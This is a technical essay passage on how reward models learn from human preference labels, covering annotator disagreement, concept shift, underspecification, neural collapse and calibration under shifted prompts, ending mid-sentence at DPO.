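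Hampton and his students found that letting people say they were unsure did not make their judgements of category membership more stable. They gave one group the choices "yes" and "no", and another group "definitely yes", "definitely no" and "not definitely sure", then asked everyone again two weeks later. The two groups changed their answers equally often, so people were no more reliable at picking out the clear cases than at deciding membership. Separating certain from uncertain answers did make people more consistent on statements of general knowledge. For preference data, this suggests that one annotator's "tie" or "controversial" label is weak evidence that a case is contested. Verdicts from many annotators would be better evidence.

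The wording of the task also affects people's judgments. Hampton and two colleagues described creatures that had come to look like another kind, such as a bird that looked like an insect after toxic contamination. When students judged both typicality and membership, 17 said the creature was still its original kind and 12 said it wasn't. When other students judged membership alone, 8 said it was and 19 said it wasn't, so adding a question about typicality reversed the majority. Annotation guidelines could plausibly do the same to verdicts on borderline harm.

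### Boundaries that move with the mix of cases

People also shift the boundaries of a concept when the distribution of cases changes. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 48 students a series of 800 computer-generated faces, drawn from 60 that ranged from unthreatening to threatening. For half the students, the share of faces from the threatening end fell from 50% to 6%. These students began to label as threatening faces they had earlier labelled harmless. The other students, who saw a constant mix, did not.

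The same thing happened with ethical judgements when 84 students played members of a research ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short proposals. One ambiguous proposal was to give participants a plant that causes itching and tell them it relieves itching. For some students, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, and these students became more likely to reject the ambiguous ones. In versions of the experiment with blue and purple dots, the effect persisted even when Levari and colleagues warned participants about the change, told them to be consistent and offered money for consistency.

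One explanation is that people judge an item partly by its rank among the items they have seen recently. The itching plant proposal ranks near the middle when a third of the others are unethical, but among the worst when almost none are. In a later experiment that supports this explanation, Levari extended the range of the rare category so that ambiguous items kept their relative position, and the effect shrank or disappeared. The shift may affect perception as well as the choice of label. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a 2025 conference abstract, reports that the mix of colours also changed how similar the colours looked to people who weren't sorting them into categories.

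Feedback can reverse the effect of prevalence on people's judgments. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) repeated the dot experiment with and without telling participants after each answer whether it was correct. When blue dots became rare, people called more ambiguous dots blue without feedback and fewer with it. In simulations, airport baggage screeners similarly miss more weapons when weapons are rare.

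Neural networks may also shift in this second direction. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor trained a small network with short-term memory on a sequence in which one category became rare. On a test with the same imbalance, the network recognised every item from the common category but only 61% of those from the rare one. It had learned from correct labels, and people who receive correct answers also lean towards the common category, so the difference Albrecht and Spektor see between the network and people may come from feedback.

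A trained reward model has fixed weights, so its score for an answer doesn't depend on the answers it scored before. The human effect could still reach the model through its training labels. If developers collect comparisons in several rounds as their policy becomes safer, annotators in the last round will see few seriously harmful answers and may object to mild ones that earlier annotators accepted. The combined dataset would then contain two standards of harm, with no record of the change. None of the experiments above asked people to compare two answers. Such comparisons may be more stable because annotators can judge each answer against the other. The results apply more directly to guard models, which are trained on judgments of single items.

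### Harm as a graded concept

Some psychologists think that harm has a similar structure to the categories of chairs and dots. Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray proposed in 2018 that people recognise harm by comparing an act with a template in which an intentional agent causes damage to a vulnerable victim. On this view, harm is a matter of degree. Kicking a child fits the template closely. Careless accounting that costs a pension fund money fits it less well, because nobody intended the loss and the victims are hard to picture. Schein and Gray also think that the more harm people perceive in an act, the more immoral they judge it.

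Critics object mainly to this link between harm and immorality. In 1993 Jonathan Haidt and colleagues described a family who ate their dog after a car had killed it, and many participants condemned the family even though the story contained no obvious victim. Schein and Gray reply that people perceive harm in such stories, whatever the experimenter intended. They may be right, but the theory becomes hard to test if any condemned act counts as one in which somebody perceives harm. There are also harms that hardly anyone condemns, such as the loss a shopkeeper suffers when a better shop opens across the road.

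For reward models, the dispute concerns what a harmlessness label records. An annotator who rejects an answer about cooking a dead pet may be reporting harm or disgust, but the label is the same either way. What people count as harmful also changes over time. Levari and colleagues cite the psychologist Nick Haslam's work on "concept creep", the gradual expansion of concepts such as abuse, bullying and trauma to cover milder cases. A reward model's predictions could therefore differ from new annotators' judgements even if it learned the old labels correctly.

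### What annotators disagree about

Developers usually publish one combined label for each preference pair, which hides any disagreement between annotators. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual annotators' judgements for two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four annotators, who said which answer was better and whether the difference was slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five annotators, who scored each answer from 1 to 5.

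A pair of answers counted as contested if annotators disagreed about which was better and at least one preference was more than slight. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were contested, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. Agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

The researchers then classified samples of the contested pairs by hand. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

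| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse in different ways | 20% | 0% |

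Most of these disagreements are about matters such as whether advice on buying a necklace should run to 53 words or 356, not about the boundary of harm. Clearer requests, like the style-specific prompts in RMGAP, would settle some of them. Safety causes more disagreement in MultiPref. In one case, a user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and one answer listed some while the other rejected the idea.

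Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from differences in what individuals want rather than from carelessness. Errors are an important exception. If two annotators miss an invented fact and two notice it, the pair of responses appears contested in the data even though the first two are wrong.

Three to five verdicts also give only a rough measure of how contested a pair is. Suppose 60% of all possible annotators prefer one answer. Four annotators drawn at random will still be unanimous 16% of the time, because $0.6^4 + 0.4^4 \approx 0.16$, so some pairs recorded as agreed are in fact contested. If 90% prefer it, four annotators will disagree 34% of the time, so some pairs recorded as contested are ones that nearly all annotators would judge the same way.

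### A split of six to four

In the earlier example, a father wants to read his daughter's private messages. One answer explains how to do it, and the other declines and suggests ways to talk to her. Six of ten annotators prefer the first answer and four prefer the second.

If the developers keep all ten votes, the average loss for a margin $m$ in favour of the first answer is

$$-0.6\log\sigma(m) - 0.4\log\sigma(-m).$$

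The loss is lowest at a margin of $m = \ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$, where the reward model predicts that 60% of judges prefer the first answer. A margin of 3 would raise the loss from 0.67 to 1.25, so training discourages overconfidence.

If the developers take a majority vote, they record only that the first answer won. The loss becomes $-\log\sigma(m)$, which falls from 0.51 at a margin of 0.41 to 0.05 at a margin of 3 and keeps falling as the margin grows. A pair on which all ten annotators agreed would produce the same label and the same loss, so the network cannot learn from this pair whether the annotators were divided or unanimous.

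It might recover some of it from similar pairs, but majority voting distorts that evidence as well. Suppose there are many requests like the father's, each with 60% support for the more permissive answer among all possible annotators. If one randomly chosen annotator labels each pair, the permissive answer wins 60% of the labels, and the best common margin is still 0.41. If ten annotators vote on each pair, it wins 79% of the pairs that don't end in a tie, and the best margin rises to 1.34. With 101 annotators, it wins 98%. Adding annotators therefore makes the majority label more likely to match the larger side, but less informative about how large that side is.

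### How reward models score contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues built reward models from Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. They measured the margin by which each model scored one answer above the other. One model learned to predict HelpSteer2's combined scores, so its margins are in points on the annotators' five-point scale. Its average margin was 1.57 on pairs where annotators agreed on a winner, 1.22 on contested pairs, 1.34 on pairs where annotators significantly preferred opposite answers, and 0.86 on pairs that most annotators called a tie.

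The measure ignores which answer the model favours, so random errors alone make it greater than zero, and the figure for ties serves as a baseline for the others. The average for contested pairs lies about halfway between those for ties and agreed preferences, so the researchers' description of the margins as "akin to" those on agreed pairs seems slightly too strong for this model. More troublingly, margins on strongly contested pairs were closer to those for agreed preferences than to those for ties, even though the average difference is zero when two annotators put one answer two points ahead and two others put the rival two points ahead. None of the disagreements in the hand-classified HelpSteer2 sample involved a refusal on safety grounds, so these numbers mostly reflect contested style and unclear requests.

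Training on every individual label made the Bradley–Terry model trained on MultiPref less confident about all pairs, including those on which no annotator had rejected the majority's choice. Its average predicted probability for the favoured answer fell from 0.79 to 0.67 on agreed pairs and from 0.66 to 0.58 on ties. Zhang and colleagues report that the models still failed to separate contested pairs from agreed ones.

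Reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each answer can represent differences between annotators in the spread of the scores. These models improved the detection of contested pairs by 0.16 in AUROC, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Language models acting as judges, like ordinary reward models, consistently picked a winner where people disagreed. This penalised systems that refused or asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request.

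A low test score does not by itself show that annotators disagreed. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, fine-tuned ten language models to predict which answer had won in HH-RLHF, a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. All ten had an AUROC below 0.74. The dataset has only one verdict per pair, so a pair that would split annotators looks the same as one whose better answer is merely hard for a model to identify.

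Oprea and Bâra then gave the models four extra pieces of information: the answer's length, whether it was a refusal, how toxic it was and how closely it matched the prompt. The best score rose to 0.84 with the same kind of labels, so at least part of the original difficulty must have come from the models rather than from disagreement among people. These features help to predict the verdicts, but annotators may not have cared about all of them.

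### When instability is faithful to people

Two annotators picked at random from the ten who judged the father's request will disagree 53% of the time. Reward models trained on labels from different people may also favour different answers, which could reflect a real difference between the people. Each model's confidence matters more than whether the models agree. If retraining changes the margin from 0.4 to −0.1, the favoured answer changes, but the predicted share of judges who prefer the permissive answer only falls from 60% to 48%. A model whose margin stays at 3 through every retraining is far more stable, but it predicts 95% support for an answer that six of the ten annotators preferred.

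This overconfidence affects the policy. Suppose the policy starts out equally likely to give either answer, and the penalty for drifting from the starting model has weight $\beta = 1$. With a margin of 0.41, the policy that best satisfies the training objective chooses the permissive answer over the other 60% of the time. With a margin of 3, it does so 95% of the time, leaving only 5% for the answer that four in ten annotators preferred. A smaller $\beta$ exaggerates both preferences, so even an accurate margin does not guarantee that the policy will reflect the split among annotators.

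A margin near zero is still a mistake when the request is easy for people to judge, such as the parent's question about blowing up balloons. To distinguish this mistake from an accurate record of disagreement, a test needs several independent verdicts on each pair and should compare the model's predicted probability with the share of votes. A test with only majority labels would count a model as fully correct if it was 95% confident in the majority's verdict on the father's request.

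## Why training can settle typical cases and leave the boundary open

Even if annotators always agreed and never made mistakes, training could settle a reward model's scores for typical cases and leave its scores for boundary cases unstable. Learning theory offers two explanations. One is underspecification, meaning that several different scoring rules fit the training data equally well. The other is that the network learns something like an average preferred answer and an average rejected answer, and scores new answers by comparing them with these prototypes.

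### Several rules with the same loss

Suppose a reward model uses only two features of an answer, the real harm it does and how alarming its wording is:

$$r = -(w_1 \times \text{harm} + w_2 \times \text{alarming wording}).$$

If answer A does $d_1$ less harm than answer B and its wording is $d_2$ less alarming, the margin in favour of A is $w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2$. Suppose the preferred answer in every training pair is one unit better on both features, so $d_1 = d_2 = 1$. The model then gives the correct label a probability of $\sigma(w_1 + w_2)$, which is 0.98 for any two weights that add up to 4.

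A parent writes that her toddler has swallowed drain cleaner. One answer warns that the child's throat may be burning and that the child could die, and tells her to call an ambulance at once. The other soothingly suggests a nap and a check-up in the morning. The first answer does less harm but is more alarming, so this pair differs by $(1, -1)$.

| Weights (harm, wording) | Typical pair (1, 1) | Boundary pair (1, −1) |
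|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| (3, 1) | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| (2, 2) | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| (1, 3) | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| (0, 4) | 0.98 | 0.02 |

All five rules have the same training loss and the same accuracy on held-out pairs of the same kind. A million more such pairs would give no information about how to divide the total between the two weights.

Theorems about accuracy don't rule out errors on boundary cases. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, under certain regularity assumptions, a neural reward model can predict preference probabilities accurately. But the error in the theorem is averaged over a distribution of pairs. If that distribution contains no pairs like the one about drain cleaner, errors on such pairs don't affect the average.

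In real preference data, the features that accompany a value seldom match it perfectly, but they may still help to predict the label. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes a reward model trained on the public dataset Skywork-Reward-Preference that learned to exploit surface cues because they predicted the chosen answer there. This is worse than a tie between rules, because training favours a cue that improves predictions and so lowers the loss. A rule can also fit the data without using all of the input. According to *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), reward models typically learn to widen the gap between chosen and rejected answers without taking the prompt into account, which may make them generalise poorly to unfamiliar prompts and answers.

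Held-out ranking accuracy can miss even severe damage of this kind. *ECHO* (2026) studied policies trained directly on preference pairs, some of which lost the ability to write normal text while still ranking held-out pairs well. The cause was a shift in the network's internal state that affected chosen and rejected answers alike, so the ranking loss barely penalised it. Across runs, ranking accuracy correlated at −0.78 with an external judge's verdicts. This result for policies doesn't show that reward models fail in the same way, but their ranking accuracy also misses any error that leaves the test rankings unchanged.

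### Which rule gradient descent finds

The loss is indifferent between the five rules in the table, but gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, is not. For a pair with difference $d$ and margin $m$, each step changes the weights by

$$\Delta w = \eta\,\sigma(-m)\,d,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. If every pair differs by $(1, 1)$, the two weights always change by the same amount. Starting from zero, they reach $(2, 2)$ when the typical pairs reach 0.98, and the model is undecided about the drain cleaner.

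The result for the blunt answer depends on the starting weights. If they start at $(0.5, -0.5)$, they reach $(2.5, 1.5)$ and the blunt answer gets 0.73; if they start at $(-0.5, 0.5)$, they reach $(1.5, 2.5)$ and it gets 0.27. Networks usually start from partly random weights, so this is one way two training runs on the same data could agree on every typical pair but disagree at the boundary. A penalty on large weights would slowly remove the difference, because $(2, 2)$ is the smallest pair of weights that adds up to 4.

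Now suppose the wording varies twice as much as the harm, so that training pairs differ by $(1, 2)$. Starting from zero, the weights grow in the same ratio and reach $(0.8, 1.6)$ when the training margin is 4. A boundary pair that differs by $(1, -2)$ then has a margin of $0.8 - 3.2 = -2.4$, which gives the less harmful answer a probability of 0.08. The weights $(4, 0)$ would fit the training data equally well but give the less harmful answer in the boundary pair a probability of 0.98.

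More generally, if the wording varies $s$ times as much as the harm, the boundary margin is $4(1-s^2)/(1+s^2)$. The margin is zero when they vary equally and 2.4 when the wording varies half as much, so gradient descent relies mainly on whichever feature varies more. In a language model, the relevant variation is in the internal state passed to the final layer, and this variation depends heavily on pre-training. Length, or how predictable the text is to a language model, might change that state more than harm does, and nobody could tell this from the labels.

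In the example with $(1, 2)$, the labels leave the boundary open, but every run that starts near zero reaches the same wrong verdict with some confidence. Real reward models can behave like this. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) tested small models trained only for harmlessness on XSTest, which mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that resemble them. The models were right on 98–100% of the items that called for a refusal and 3–7% of those that called for an answer, where guessing would have been right half the time.

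### How a classifier becomes a nearest-centre rule

The prototype account draws on a discovery about image classifiers. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks and kept going long after the networks had stopped making mistakes on the training images. As the loss continued to fall, four changes occurred together, which they call neural collapse:

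1. The internal states of all training images in a class converge on the average for that class.
2. The class averages, measured from the overall average, become equally long and as far apart as possible. With three classes they point 120 degrees apart, and with two they point in opposite directions.
3. The final layer's weights for each class line up with that class's average.
4. The network assigns an image to the class whose average is nearest.

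The last property follows from the others. Let $h$ be an image's internal state and $\mu_c$ the average for class $c$, both measured from the overall average. If the weights for each class are a fixed multiple of $\mu_c$, the network picks the class with the largest $\mu_c \cdot h$. And since

$$\lVert h - \mu_c\rVert^2 = \lVert h\rVert^2 - 2\,\mu_c\cdot h + \lVert \mu_c\rVert^2$$

and all the averages are equally long, that is also the class with the smallest distance. The algebra of linear scores alone could not show that the points of comparison are the averages of the training data, but neural collapse implies it.

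Suppose we plot answers with harm on the horizontal axis and alarming wording on the vertical axis. The average rejected answer is at $(1, 1)$ and the average preferred answer is at $(0, 0)$. The blunt answer about drain cleaner, which is harmless but alarming, is a boundary case at $(0, 1)$, exactly one unit from each average. It would be labelled rejected if the rejected average moved to $(0.9, 1)$, and preferred if that average moved to $(1.1, 1)$. An answer at $(0.9, 0.9)$ is 0.14 from the rejected average and 1.27 from the preferred one, so the two averages would have to move a combined distance of at least 1.13 to change its label.

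Centres computed from a large dataset hardly move when the data is resampled. If each coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.5, the average of 10,000 answers has a standard error of 0.005, so a fresh sample would relabel only cases very close to the midline. On this account, retraining could reverse many boundary labels only if it also changed the network's internal representation, moving both the centres and the new cases.

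The nearest-centre rule also differs from human judgements of typicality. People rate the central examples of a category as the most typical, but the rule rejects an answer at $(3, 3)$ more strongly than one at the rejected centre itself, because the difference between the squared distances to the two centres is 10 for the first and 2 for the second.

### Whether reward models have prototypes

No published study appears to have demonstrated neural collapse in a reward model, and there is reason to doubt that it fully occurs in them. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, list the conditions under which researchers normally expect it: few classes, equal numbers of examples in each, labels free of noise, and training that continues well past zero error. If "preferred" and "rejected" count as the classes, preference data meet the first two conditions, since every pair supplies one example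 of each. The third condition fails because annotators often disagree, and the fourth usually fails because developers train reward models briefly, often for a single pass through the data.

The pairwise loss is a further obstacle to exact collapse. If a labeller ranks answer A above B and B above C, then B is preferred in one pair and rejected in another, so its internal state $h_B$ cannot be at both the preferred and the rejected centre. The differences within pairs cannot all collapse to the same vector $\delta$ either. If $h_A - h_B = \delta$ and $h_B - h_C = \delta$, then $h_A - h_C = 2\delta$, which equals $\delta$ only if $\delta$ is zero and the model cannot tell any of the answers apart. Full rankings such as those used for InstructGPT therefore rule out exact collapse. Datasets in which each answer appears in only one pair don't have this problem.

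The choice of optimiser may also matter. In *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained small image models more than 3,900 times. Collapse often emerged with the optimiser Adam but not with AdamW, a variant commonly used to fine-tune language models. In one comparison, the mismatch between final-layer weights and class averages, which is zero under full collapse, ended at 0.29 with Adam and 0.78 with AdamW. The difference arises because Adam treats weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, as part of the gradient, whereas AdamW applies it separately.

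The proof tracks whether the weight vectors of all classes add up to zero, as collapse requires. A scalar reward model has only one weight vector $w$, which makes it equivalent to a two-class classifier with vectors $w/2$ and $-w/2$. These always add up to zero, so the proof doesn't carry over to reward models, though the measured mismatch is still a reason for caution.

Ordinary classifiers often fall short of collapse too. In theory, collapse is the best solution for several kinds of network, and *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) extends such results to the architecture behind language models. *CÆNL* (2026) summarises that result as approximate collapse in particular regularised models, with a closer approximation in deeper models. However, Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neural Collapse by Design* that standard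 training rarely reaches the best solution, because a network can keep lowering its loss by enlarging its outputs without improving the angles between classes.

Collapse can also be partial. Wu and Papyan trained 230 small language models on simple children's stories, treating each possible next token (a word or part of a word) as a class. All four conditions fail in this setting. For instance, over half the text sequences began with "Once upon a time", but only three-quarters of those continued with a comma, so the same context had different labels. Even so, with larger models and longer training, the internal states for each class became less spread out and predictions agreed more often with the nearest-centre rule. The final-layer weights did not line up better with the class averages.

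A network may behave as if it had prototypes even without collapse. In *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026) discarded the trained final layer of large vision, language and audio models and classified examples by comparing them with class averages. The results closely tracked those of a trained layer, although the internal states within each class remained widely spread. On a standard set of 1,000 image classes, one vision model averaged 85.5% accuracy.

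The errors came from the direction of each class's spread. When the researchers rotated the spreads at random, keeping their size and the class averages unchanged, accuracy rose to 100%. The original spreads pointed towards the averages of a few related classes, as when a language model's internal states for "cookie" spread towards those for "food" and "delicious". If the same holds for reward models, a frank answer about poisons would be shifted towards the average harmful answer because their content is related, and the model's mistakes at the boundary would be systematic.

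There is also a simpler route to a prototype rule. Suppose a developer freezes the language model and trains only the final layer, starting from zero. Every margin is then zero, so every pair contributes with a weight of one half, and the first step over the whole dataset gives

$$w = \tfrac{\eta}{2}\,(\mu_{+} - \mu_{-}),$$

where $\mu_{+}$ and $\mu_{-}$ are the average internal states of the preferred and rejected answers. That is exactly the direction of a prototype rule. Later steps give more weight to pairs the model still gets wrong, which pulls the rule away from the averages. Brief training thus makes neural collapse less likely but this kind of prototype more likely. How much of it survives in practice is unclear, since developers usually train the whole network and often start the final layer from random weights.

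The closest measurements come from language models. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) found that the internal states for chosen and rejected answers formed two clusters, which disappeared when the labels were shuffled. The paper takes this as confirmation of a preference signal, but shuffling would also remove clusters caused by answer length, so the check shows only that the labels correlate with something in the internal state. Preference training increased the separation only modestly, and the choice of dataset affected it more.

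Testing whether a reward model judges by prototypes would take more than finding two clusters on a plot. *CÆNL* points out that the ratio of within-class to between-class spread cannot by itself establish collapse, because it doesn't check the angles, the alignment of the weights or agreement with the nearest-centre rule. A researcher could replace the reward model's final-layer weights with $\mu_{+} - \mu_{-}$ and see whether the rankings of boundary pairs change. Until someone reports such a test, the prototype account is a hypothesis.

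If reward models did collapse, they would score unfamiliar answers less reliably, as well as boundary ones. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) studied image classifiers trained on a single kind of picture, such as satellite photographs or tissue samples. On six of eight datasets, the internal states varied in only about as many directions as there were classes, because learning the labels did not require any others. A detector set to accept 95% of familiar images could therefore also accept more than half of the images from a completely different subject. Fine-tuning a broadly pre-trained model had a similar effect, and most reward models are fine-tuned. An answer unlike anything in the preference data might then land near one of the centres and get a confident score.

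### Whether the loss neglects close pairs

One objection to both accounts is that the Bradley–Terry loss concentrates on the boundary as training goes on. The gradient of the loss with respect to a pair's margin $m$ has magnitude $\sigma(-m)$, which is 0.018 at a margin of 4 and 0.5 at a margin of 0. The gradient for an undecided pair is therefore about 28 times as large as for a typical pair the model has already learned. If the model is confidently wrong, the gradient is larger still, at 0.92 for a margin of −2.4.

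This is correct as far as the margin goes, but the whole update depends on something else too. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, show that for the final layer its size is

$$\sigma(-m)\,\lVert h_{+} - h_{-}\rVert,$$

where $h_{+}$ and $h_{-}$ are the internal states for the preferred and rejected answers. If an undecided pair is 0.1 apart, the update has size 0.05. A pair that is 2 apart and already has a margin of 2 produces an update of 0.24, nearly five times as large, although the model ranks it correctly.

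Xie and colleagues divided out the distance between the two answers in the network's internal state and trained reward models in four settings, combining two language models with two datasets. Accuracy rose by more than 5 percentage points on average for reasoning pairs, where one small mistake may separate two nearly identical solutions. For safety pairs, it changed by 0, +2.5, +0.1 and −1.1 points. Safety pairs had less to gain because they are much further apart, since one answer often refuses and the other complies. The distance effect could explain why a reward model misses a subtle error in a long answer, but it poorly explains mistakes about whether to refuse.

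A more general limit is the number of boundary pairs. Return to the two-feature model and let a share $p$ of the training pairs differ by $(1, -1)$, all with correct labels. The directions $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are perpendicular, so the two margins grow independently. Starting from zero and taking very small steps, the boundary margin $m$ after training time $t$ satisfies

$$m + e^{m} - 1 = 2pt,$$

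and the typical margin satisfies the same equation with $1-p$ in place of $p$. If one pair in a hundred is a boundary pair, the boundary margin is only 0.27 when the typical margin reaches 4. The model is then right about typical pairs with 98% confidence and gives the correct boundary answer 57%. At that point each boundary pair pulls 24 times as hard as each typical pair, but there are 99 times as many typical pairs. Reaching 88% at the boundary would take about 14 times as much training. With one boundary pair in ten, the figure is already 85% when typical pairs reach 98%.

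Noise in the labels makes this worse. If annotators mislabel 30% of the boundary pairs, and these are still one in a hundred, the model assigns the correct boundary answer a probability of only 53% by the time it reaches 98% on typical pairs. Even unlimited training could raise the boundary figure only to 70%, the share of correct labels. Since people contradict themselves and one another most on borderline cases, scarce and noisy boundary labels may matter more than any defect in the loss. Collecting more boundary pairs, with several careful labels for each, would address both problems.

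### Where the two accounts disagree

The prototype and underspecification accounts both predict stable verdicts on typical pairs, so an experiment has to use other cases to distinguish them. A researcher could freeze a language model and retrain the final layer on the same data from different random starts. A pure prototype rule would give the same verdicts each time, because the averages would be the same. Underspecification predicts that verdicts could differ, but only on pairs that separate features that occurred together in training. They could differ even when those pairs are far from the midpoint between the averages.

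Adding pairs that separate the two features would also distinguish the accounts. Suppose 900 training pairs differ by $(1, 1)$ and 100 by $(1, -1)$. The average difference is $(1, 0.8)$, so a prototype rule would wrongly rank a pair that differs by $(1, -2)$, with a margin proportional to $1 - 1.6 = -0.6$. Gradient descent reaches weights of about $(2.9, 1.1)$ by the time the preferred answer in typical pairs has a probability of 0.98, and these weights give the less harmful answer in the $(1, -2)$ pair a probability of 0.65. A modest number of separating pairs can rule out a bad rule under the underspecification account, but under the prototype account they help only in proportion to how far they move the averages.

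The accounts can also be true together, because features that co-occur in the data shape the averages. The blunt answer about drain cleaner tied at $(0, 1)$ because rejected answers were usually both harmful and alarming. If wording had varied independently of harm, the centres might have been at $(1, 0.5)$ for rejected answers and $(0, 0.5)$ for preferred ones, and the blunt answer would have been clearly closer to the preferred centre. An answer of middling harm, at $(0.5, 0.5)$, would still have tied. The prototype account therefore predicts that some boundary cases stay unstable even after developers have separated harm from every feature that accompanies it.

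## Accuracy and calibration when prompts, responses or datasets change

Developers usually test a reward model on preference pairs held out from training, but these can barely distinguish scoring rules that differ only on unusual pairs. To test reward models on other kinds of pairs, researchers have translated or scrambled the texts, used a second dataset, and changed the request while keeping the answers the same.

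### Measuring accuracy and calibration

Pairwise accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the reward model gives the preferred answer the higher score. Guessing gives 50%. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. The tester sorts the pairs into bins by confidence, which is the larger of the two preference probabilities, and calculates

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\big|,$$

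where $n_m$ of the $n$ pairs fall into bin $m$, $\text{acc}_m$ is the share of them that the model ranks correctly, and $\text{conf}_m$ is its average confidence in them.

Suppose a test has 100 pairs. On 60 of them, the model's average confidence is 95% and it ranks 54 (90%) correctly. On the other 40, its average confidence is 60% and it ranks 20 (50%) correctly. Its accuracy is 74%, and its ECE is $0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.10 = 0.07$.

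A reward model can do well on accuracy and badly on calibration, or the reverse. If it gave every pair a margin of zero and chose at random, its confidence and accuracy would both be 50%, so its expected calibration error would be zero although it had learned nothing. Multiplying all of a model's scores by ten wouldn't change its accuracy, but it would increase a margin of 0.4 to 4 and raise the confidence in that pair from 60% to 98%.

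Accuracy and calibration often improve together. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports both on RewardBench, a widely used set of preference pairs. The language model Qwen-2.5-32B had an accuracy of 69.6% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 26.7%. A reward model that predicts a probability for each quality rating had an accuracy of 81.0% and an ECE of 10.6%, and a version with further tuning reached 90.9% and 5.2%.

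Calibration matters because policy training depends on the size of rewards as well as their ranking. *SWE-RM* (2025), a study of reward models for software-engineering agents, treats the score as the probability that an attempt succeeds. If attempts that score 0.7 succeed only half the time, their reward is 0.2 too high, and training reinforces them more than their success rate justifies.

### Translated and scrambled summaries

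In 2023 LeVine and colleagues measured the accuracy and calibration of a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. Each prompt was an English text to summarise, and the two responses were summaries of it, as in the model's training data. They machine-translated the texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, one language at a time.

| Text to summarise | Summaries | Accuracy | ECE |
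|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the summaries reduced accuracy by 6.6 points, compared with 2.0 for translating the texts. It also made calibration worse, whereas translating the texts improved it slightly. If the model was overconfident in every confidence bin, its expected calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Its average confidence would then have been about 87% on English pairs and 86% on pairs with translated summaries, so its confidence would hardly have fallen as its accuracy dropped.

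The researchers also inserted, deleted or replaced words at random to vary the size of the shift. Light scrambling reduced accuracy faster than confidence, so the model became more overconfident. When the summaries were heavily scrambled, confidence fell as well, and calibration ended up better than on the original summaries. This is probably because the model has little basis for choosing between two strings of mostly random words, so the margin shrinks and its confidence approaches 50%, which matches the accuracy of guessing. LeVine and colleagues caution that the original labels may not hold for such text.

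Overconfidence was therefore worst for summaries that had changed only a little. The translated summaries gave results similar to scrambling with a probability of about 15% per word. The researchers tentatively attribute this to pre-training on many languages. If the pattern also holds for shifts in subject or values, an unusual request in ordinary English would be riskier than gibberish, because its wording would not lower the model's confidence. The experiment covered one reward model and one task, so it can only suggest this.

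Scrambling the texts had little effect, even when the words were random. This is hard to explain if the model was checking each summary against its text, but it fits Mao and colleagues' finding that reward models often neglect the prompt. A small drop in accuracy under prompt shift may therefore mean either that the model understands the new prompts or that it made little use of the old ones.

### Detecting unfamiliar pairs

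If a reward model's confidence doesn't reveal that a pair is unfamiliar, another number might. LeVine and colleagues tried the energy score, which comes from work on classifiers. For a pair of answers A and B to prompt $x$ it is

$$-\log\big(e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}\big).$$

A classifier's raw outputs tend to be higher for inputs that resemble its training examples, so a high energy suggests an unfamiliar input. The method had modest success with reward models, with an AUROC of 0.73 for pairs with translated summaries, 0.63 for pairs with translated texts and 0.77 when both were in another language. A threshold that accepts 95% of the English pairs, the conventional level for such tests, would also accept about 71% of the pairs with translated summaries.

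One reason to expect this is that the training loss ignores any constant added to both scores. Scores of 3 and 1 fit a pair as well as scores of −1 and −3, but the first two give an energy of −3.13 and the second two give 0.87. Any relationship between energy and familiarity is therefore a by-product of the network's initialisation and training. The method would also miss boundary cases that are common in the training data.

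### Explicit and implicit reward models

Many developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves. The method relies on a property of the RLHF objective. For a given reward $r$ and penalty weight $\beta$, the policy that best satisfies the objective is

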